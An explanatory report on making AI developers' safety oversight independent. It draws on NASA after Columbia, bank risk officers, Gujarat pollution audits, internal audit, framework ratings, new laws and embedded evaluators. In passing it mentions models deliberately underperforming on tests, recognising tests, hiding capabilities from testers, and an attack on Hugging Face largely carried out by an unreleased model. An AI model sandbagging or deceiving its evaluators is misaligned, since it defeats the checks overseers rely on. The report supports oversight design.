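Reviewers without the Board's hindsight had described the same weakness long before the accident. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the investigating commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office at headquarters but did not give its head direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money.

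In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. It recommended central funding for safety staff, which NASA never introduced. An assessment team repeated the warning about independence in 1999. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch, which would have let it stop any flight.

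NASA put its most independent safety staff at the top of the agency, where they did the least checking. An AI developer could make the same mistake by creating a board safety committee but leaving the evaluation team's budget under the head of research. The committee's members might be free to say anything, but they would depend on test results from staff who lacked that freedom.

Independence did not guarantee good judgment either. Congress had created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a formally independent body, after a fatal fire. In 1996 the panel reviewed a plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor and concluded that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. The Board later found that the contract had weakened and complicated NASA's safety system.

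### The technical authority

The Board recommended that NASA establish an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for costs or schedules. It would write the shuttle's technical standards, analyse hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly with a part that fails to meet a requirement. Board member Stephen Turcotte, whom Warwick quotes at FlightGlobal, said the programme "should not be deciding its own margins". The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control over all shuttle safety staff.

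The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had left more than 36 per cent of them unreviewed for ten years. Under the Board's plan, a manager who wanted to fly with such a part would need a waiver from somebody who gained nothing from launching on time. At an AI developer, the equivalent official would have no stake in the launch and would decide what a safety threshold meant and whether a model could be released without meeting a requirement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has much of this power, but the co-founders who have held the post had a stake in the launches.

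A technical authority makes decisions, whereas internal audit reviews them later. The Board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the people who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, compared with one-year terms for members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones.

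These comparisons are encouraging but weak evidence, because the Board picked organisations already known for safety. The organisations also differed from NASA in their training, budgets and equipment. The Navy, for instance, gave its staff extensive training on past accidents and granted few exceptions to its submarine safety rules. An agency that copied only the separate authority might benefit much less.

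The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted". NASA's own follow-up review accepted the board's diagnosis. Its chapter *Organizational Structure* states that the agency's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". NASA later created a technical authority under its chief engineer.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions without a disaster before it retired in 2011. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. The shuttle had suffered two disasters in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely without any reform.

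### Measuring the strength of bank risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer has a job similar to that of a safety officer at NASA. Traders can earn large bonuses from bets that usually pay a little but occasionally lose a great deal, and the risk officer has to notice these bets and restrain the traders. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) investigated whether banks with stronger risk officers and more attentive directors took fewer such risks. They studied 72 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) that together held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

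They built an index from six facts that they collected by hand, mostly from the companies' annual filings.

| Part of the index | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
| That person is an executive officer | 40% |
| That person is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
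| The board's risk committee has an independent director with experience in finance | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gave more weight to measures that tended to occur together, so the economists didn't have to choose the weights themselves. The pay data were incomplete because companies have to disclose only what their five best-paid executives earn. For a risk officer outside that group, the economists assumed a salary just below the fifth executive's.

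Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", which is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. A bank that scored one standard deviation above the average had about 11 per cent less tail risk in the crisis. If the scores followed a bell curve, that bank would be ahead of about five in six banks.

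From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5 to 13 per cent less tail risk the following year, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7 per cent on its worst days, and the largest of these estimates would reduce that to about 4.1 per cent. A strong risk officer may have been worth having, but these estimates are too small to suggest that one could make a reckless bank safe.

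### Why cautious banks may choose strong officers

A cautious chief executive may both avoid risky loans and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the bank would do well in a crisis even if the officer achieved nothing. Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them, which would make strong officers look less useful than they are.

To see which was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at banks that had suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks matched their controls to their risks, these banks should have strengthened their controls the most. Instead, they had weaker controls than other banks in the following years. This fits the idea that a bank has a lasting attitude to risk, which affects both how much risk it takes and how strong a risk officer it wants. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite earlier work by Fahlenbrach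 and colleagues, who found that the banks that did worst in 1998 were among the worst performers again in 2007 and 2008.

Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for banks' lasting attitudes to risk by comparing each bank with itself in other years. Tail risk was still lower after a bank's score had risen. But a bank that became more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To address this, they predicted each bank's later score from the improvement in the scores of other banks of a similar size between 1998 and 2000, because one bank's change in attitude should not affect how its peers organise themselves. The link with lower risk remained.

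This test helps but is not conclusive. Banks of similar size may have faced similar pressure from regulators, and a 1999 law opened new kinds of business to them. Either could have affected both their controls and their risks. The economists claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, and they believe both explanations matter in practice.

In an early draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with strong risk controls held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. By 2012, neither link was statistically significant once they took fuller account of the banks' size. Avoiding those securities would have been the most obvious way for a risk officer to help, so it is less clear how banks with strong controls limited their losses. Research they cite by Keys and colleagues (2009)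 gives some support for an effect on lending. Mortgage lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of the top executives' pay had fewer loan defaults, but this might be because cautious lenders also choose to pay their risk managers well.

The index measures a risk officer's status better than her independence. It leaves out who can dismiss her, whom she reports to and whether she can stop a trade, so a well-paid risk officer who always agreed with the chief executive would get a high score. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one could not explain why some banks did better than others.

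When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the parts of the index, the risk officer's relative pay was linked mainly to higher profits in the crisis. The quality of the board's risk committee was linked to fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns. An AI developer might therefore gain more from directors who understand the technology and meet often than from giving its safety chief a grander title. This conclusion is tentative because neither part alone had a clear link with tail risk when the economists compared each bank with itself over the longer period.

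### The pollution auditors' false reports

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution from the plant's pipes and chimneys, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

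In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists describe how they worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

| | Ordinary system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
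| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year |
| Who rechecked the readings | Usually nobody | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random 20 per cent without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the rechecks |

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The ordinary fee was lower than that, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

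Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the ordinary system, which let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' figures with independent ones. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors placed 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

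The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the experimental system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. This is some of the best evidence that independence matters even when the people stay the same. A company may be right to vouch for the integrity of its evaluation team, but the same people might still report differently if someone else chose and paid them.

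### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed the plants again. Plants in the experimental system were releasing about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) less pollution than those in the ordinary system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the highest readings reduces it by between a third and a half, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

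The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest auditors could influence the plants because owners expected the regulator to use what they reported.

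Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the experimental system became eligible at the same time, so the evidence for the bonus is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

Each change may also have depended on the others. An auditor the plant did not choose could still accept a bribe, or invent the figures to save time, if nobody checked the readings. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even when somebody checked the readings. The experiment combined independence with enough money and surprise checks, so it does not show that independence alone would have been enough.

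Outsiders can be as dependent as employees. The pollution auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but many reported what their customers wanted. An outside assessor whom an AI developer chooses and pays has a similar reason to be lenient. METR's unpaid reviews avoid part of this problem, though it still depends on the developers for access.

### What carries over to AI developers

The auditors in Gujarat applied a fixed limit for particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, which the plants could not change. AI developers write their own thresholds, often in words that leave room for argument. Anthropic's current threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and two honest evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about that. It would be hard to pay evaluators a bonus for accuracy, because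 nobody would know the right answer.

NASA's technical authority could also start from a long list of engineering requirements. An equivalent at an AI developer would first have to write many of its own. Writing them might be its most useful job, since whoever sets a threshold has a great deal of power over what passes, but it would need people who understood the models as well as the developer's engineers do.

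Repeating a measurement is easier for AI models than for industrial plants in one respect. A plant's emissions may change between an audit and a recheck ten days later, but a developer can save a model and rerun an automated test on exactly the same version. If the developer also keeps the settings and surrounding software, a second team should get nearly the same result. A large difference would suggest that somebody made a mistake or reported the test badly.

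Tests that depend on experts are much harder to repeat, because the result varies with the time and skill each team puts in. Two honest teams could therefore get different results, so a discrepancy would be poor evidence of a false report.

Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors would come and could run their pollution controls harder that day, much as a model may deliberately underperform on a test. Surprise visits helped at the plants, but a model may recognise an unannounced test from its contents.

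The regulator's powers to close a plant or withdraw an auditor's certificate are the hardest part of the Gujarat system for a developer to copy. Because government testing is only voluntary in the United States, an evaluator's findings go mainly to executives who may want to launch anyway. A board could do part of the regulator's job if it received the findings directly and was willing to stop a release.

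Random assignment would also be difficult, because few organisations can test the most capable AI models and some specialise in only one kind of risk, whereas the experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. Developers could still pay into a common fund and let somebody else choose the assessor. The assessor would then have no reason to please a particular developer, though it might still have reason to please the industry as a whole.

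Nobody can yet repeat the bank study for AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli had 72 companies, years of accounts and a crisis that exposed bad decisions. There are only a few leading AI developers, and a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years, or cause harm that nobody traces to the company. Researchers would have to measure something more immediate, such as how often an evaluation team's finding changed a release.

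A developer could adopt the surprise recheck now. A separate team, with a budget that the board approves, could rerun one in five of the developer's automated safety tests, chosen at random. Internal audit could do this if it had the technical staff. The evaluation team should not know in advance which tests will be rerun, and the board should see every large difference between the original and repeat results before the launch.

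## Internal audit, and what law now requires of developers' own oversight

The people who rerun a developer's safety tests should not report to the executives waiting for the results. Listed companies usually employ internal auditors who have this independence, although most have a background in finance. Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had a unit to check whether its risk management worked. Since then, lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to regulate how developers organise their own oversight, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

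### What internal auditors could check

Schuett's main concern is that the board learns about risks mostly from the executives responsible for managing them. He gives the example of OpenAI's directors, who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. He doesn't claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome, but directors with their own source of information would have had firmer grounds for their decision.

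He also gives four reasons why a developer's safety tests might mislead its board, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- The developer may never have tested for a particular danger. Auditors could examine how it chose its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- A laboratory result may say little about how the model behaves in real use. Auditors could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, and so learn how far to trust them.
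- The people who built the model may also have tested it, and may play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge them.
- The model may hide what it can do. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for this.

Testing whether a model can deceive its testers is research rather than ordinary auditing, and Schuett himself compares it with the work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. He also proposes that auditors check whether a developer follows its own frontier safety framework, which is easier and could come first. Because a pause in development is very expensive, executives have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could read the documents, attend the meetings and interview the staff to find out whether anyone seriously considered the opposite conclusion. At OpenAI, they could have established whether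 anyone argued in August 2026 that the rule for Critical models required a complete halt to work on Astra.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies have the same weakness as the research on bank risk officers, since a well-run company is probably more likely to pay for good auditors. None of the studies he cites covered an AI developer.

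### The limits Schuett concedes

Internal auditors can delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work could have taken further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in the company's own interest, because rushed releases are costly too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is only partly convincing, because investors could see Bard's mistakes immediately but might never learn that a company had tested a model badly for biological risks.

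Senior managers can also capture the auditors informally, so Schuett recommends supplementing internal audit with outside auditors, independent testers and ethics boards. The quality of an internal audit also depends heavily on the individual auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, and no established method exists for auditing an AI developer's safety work. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

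Internal auditors need cooperation even when they are formally independent. Schuett draws on research by Merhout and Havelka into what makes audits of computer systems succeed. The success factors they identify include support from senior management and quick answers from the people under review. Even if the board protects the chief auditor's job, it can't easily make a busy research team explain its work well.

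Schuett concludes that these problems are reasons to design the unit carefully but don't outweigh its benefits. He adds that the first developer to set one up would get most of the good publicity. That is an incentive to act, but he also notes a worry in the literature on outside auditing that organisations may care more about being seen to have an audit than about what it finds.

### Who would do the auditing

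Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the unit. They base their judgements on professional standards and experience elsewhere, since no developer has tried all three.

| | Employees only | Employees and outside specialists | Outside firm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong if they report to the board, but outsiders may doubt a company that marks its own work | Outsiders take part in the most important audits | Looks strong, unless the firm also sells the company other services |
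| Expertise | Know the systems; may have to learn auditing | Combines inside knowledge with specialist skills | Knows auditing; knows the company's systems less well |
| Access | Sensitive material stays inside the company | Company can keep the most sensitive files for its own auditors | Company must share widely or accept a weaker audit |
| Cost | Slow and expensive to build | Small permanent staff, with extra help when needed; harder to coordinate | Quick to start, but may be expensive |

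They favour the mixed arrangement, with a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A young company could also begin with outsiders and build its own team later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

The mixed arrangement is sensible, but its independence depends on what the company withholds from the outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues suggest that these specialists could work from written answers when the evidence is too sensitive to share, as METR largely did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. The specialists would then rely on someone inside the company to describe the evidence honestly. The company's chief auditor would have to check those answers against the evidence, so it matters more that the board controls the auditor's appointment.

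### What auditors need to see, and how often

How much an audit can establish depends on the information auditors use. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve any access to a model's weights, the files containing the trained model. The policy document shows only that the rule exists. System documentation shows whether the software is supposed to enforce it. Interviews and incident records may reveal that engineers share a password when in a hurry, and the access logs show how often one person got in alone. Gomez and colleagues cite the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow procedures that looked adequate on paper.

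The most informative records are also the most dangerous to share, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Gomez and colleagues recommend secure rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. OpenAI used similar limits when it let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini. If a company refuses access even on these terms, Gomez and colleagues say, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check.

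Timing is a harder problem, because companies usually audit their riskiest activities once a year, and a leading AI developer may release several major models in that time. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits of governance, which changes slowly, and more frequent audits of whatever changes fastest. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, but even those would be far too slow for an emergency like OpenAI's in July 2026, when only monitoring staff with the power to stop a test could have helped. Auditors could, however, have checked months earlier whether the staff had that power.

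### What twelve developers promise

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentioned, 50 per cent if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent if its approach was exemplary. One researcher initially scored each company's governance, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

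Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A few companies scored well on internal oversight, but most scored almost nothing.

| Criterion | Best scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight companies: 0% |
| Board committee overseeing risk | OpenAI and Naver 90%; Anthropic 25% | Nine companies: 10% or less |
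| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10% | Seven companies: 0% |

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what their frameworks say, not on what the companies do. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit because its framework mentions that the company's ordinary governance procedures, "including independent internal audit", apply to the framework. The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. Meta and Amazon scored zero, but Schuett reported in 2022 that the large technology companies had internal auditors. Those auditors may be examining AI safety without the frameworks mentioning it, or they may never have examined it.

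High scores need the same caution. OpenAI earned 90 per cent for its board committee, which can demand reports and review management's decisions, although the framework doesn't require the committee to finish a review before a release. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only whether a process existed, not how good it was. They also scored an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

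G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38 per cent for governance, second only to Anthropic's 49. It promises annual outside audits and has a risk committee of senior managers. But SaferAI, the organisation that produced the study, had helped to write G42's framework. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. It also cautions that strict promises may be less of a burden on a company that isn't close to building the most dangerous models.

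A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere for each governance criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are failing to adopt oversight methods that already exist, whereas better ways of measuring AI risk may still need to be invented. This is plausible, since banks have had risk committees and auditors for decades, but no company has tried the whole combination.

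### Duties in force in Europe and California

The study's findings matter more now that governments have given these frameworks legal weight. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

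Commitment 8 of the Code requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing its management of systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. These closely match the roles of the board and the three lines. A company can satisfy this commitment by giving oversight to a board committee, ownership to executives such as the head of research, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Assurance can go to a chief auditor, supported by an internal audit unit or equivalent.

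The separation of monitoring from research is the strictest of these conditions. In 2024 Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer as well. A company that relied on one person in both posts for its monitoring would not meet that condition. The Code is more flexible about auditors, because it accepts an equivalent to internal audit. As Gomez and colleagues read it, the results must reach the board or a similar body, but the company decides who does the work and how. A company could therefore comply in form by having a small compliance team write an annual memo.

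California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works differently. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the developer carries it out. The law doesn't require a risk officer, a board committee or an audit unit. OpenAI, for example, can comply while letting its chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group, because its framework allows this.

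Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely. OpenAI has already been accused of a violation under this law, over GPT-5.3-Codex, and responded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

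SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should cover most evaluation teams. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform officers and directors of the reports at least quarterly.

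This makes evaluators more independent, because they now have a protected way to report concerns without going through the executive who sets their budget. But an engineer who works on products and happens to discover a danger still has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. The list of protected recipients also leaves out outside evaluators, which became important once developers started inviting them in.

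### Audits to come and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual outside audits from 2028. Their value will depend a good deal on what the auditors are allowed to assess. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside check, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. An auditor with the same remit in Illinois could confirm that a company followed its procedures without assessing whether the model it released was dangerous.

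On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports that the president encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

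The word "or" lets companies choose between an auditor, who would normally examine how a company makes decisions, and an evaluator, who might only test its models. A developer could therefore meet the accord's wording by hiring excellent testers and still leave its release decisions unexamined.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; companies may show compliance by other means than the Code | Named responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance |
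| California SB 53 | In force | A published framework that the company follows; protected reporting by risk staff |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual outside audits |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Internal controls, a board committee, and an outside auditor or evaluator |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord calls for. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

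Until then, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI had invited them to examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests, including for autonomy, deception and hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing shortly before release is not enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's controls, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo stands to gain from the arrangement it recommends, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument. Most of the harmful activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

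Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the team has six members, that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and that Anthropic has given them computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis. This is a substantial improvement, because every company in the study of the twelve frameworks scored zero for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

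OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR is also working with Anthropic, so its terms at the two companies can be compared. According to the terms thezvi quotes, METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI within one large reinforcement learning run, but only with the access and resources the two sides have agreed. If METR noticed something odd in a different training run, it would apparently have to ask permission to look. Its staff at Anthropic should be able to follow such a lead much more easily.

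By early December, METR had spent several weeks inside Anthropic, while OpenAI's programme had barely begun. Apollo's assignment will run into 2027. It lasts about four months, slightly longer than the usual interval between major releases, so OpenAI may have a new leading model before Apollo finishes with the current ones.

### Whether they depend on the host

An embedded evaluator seems to combine the advantages of an employee and an outsider. She sits near the engineers and learns of problems early, but another organisation pays her and decides whether to promote her. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the checker can change what the checker reports.

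Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's money to survive, but the people in that group would have good reason to dislike a damaging report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, and acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for funding, access or reporting.

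Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Its staff will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

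METR's hosts don't fund it, but it still needs their permission to be there. Either company could decline to invite it back after a critical report. Doing so would be embarrassing while the public is paying attention, but perhaps much easier in two years. A law, or a long contract that only the board could end, would protect the evaluators better than a chief executive's pledge.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outsiders. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were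 now afraid to speak. If that is true, it could harm the assessments whatever the reason for the dismissals, because staff who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less.

OpenAI also limits what Apollo may publish from its conversations with employees, which adds to the difficulty. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is useful because frequent refusals would themselves be informative.

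The published terms give embedded evaluators no power to stop anything. An outside evaluator working alongside OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 might have understood the ExploitGym alert better than they did, but could only have argued with them and written about it afterwards.

### How much assurance an outside audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to help people tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. At level 1, auditors spend a limited time on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for advanced AI in general. At level 2, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or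 4. At level 4, auditors would monitor continuously and could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

By this standard, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was close to level 1, because the investigators depended on OpenAI's staff for their records. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to what level 2 requires, although it will also matter how much of the company METR examines and whether it checks what staff tell it. OpenAI's four assessments are harder to place because they examine a few questions in depth but concentrate on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors also cover misuse, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction.

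The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief visit as a full audit. They may also lead companies to look for whichever auditor grants level 2 most easily. To prevent this, the paper recommends standard terms, oversight of the auditors and limits on people moving between auditors and developers. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organisations that would get more work if developers took its advice but would also have to meet its demands themselves.

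The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after a major new release. It would let companies publish a shortened report to protect secrets, provided the board received the full one. An internal audit unit could then check whether management had dealt with each finding and whether the conclusions still applied to the model the company was about to release.
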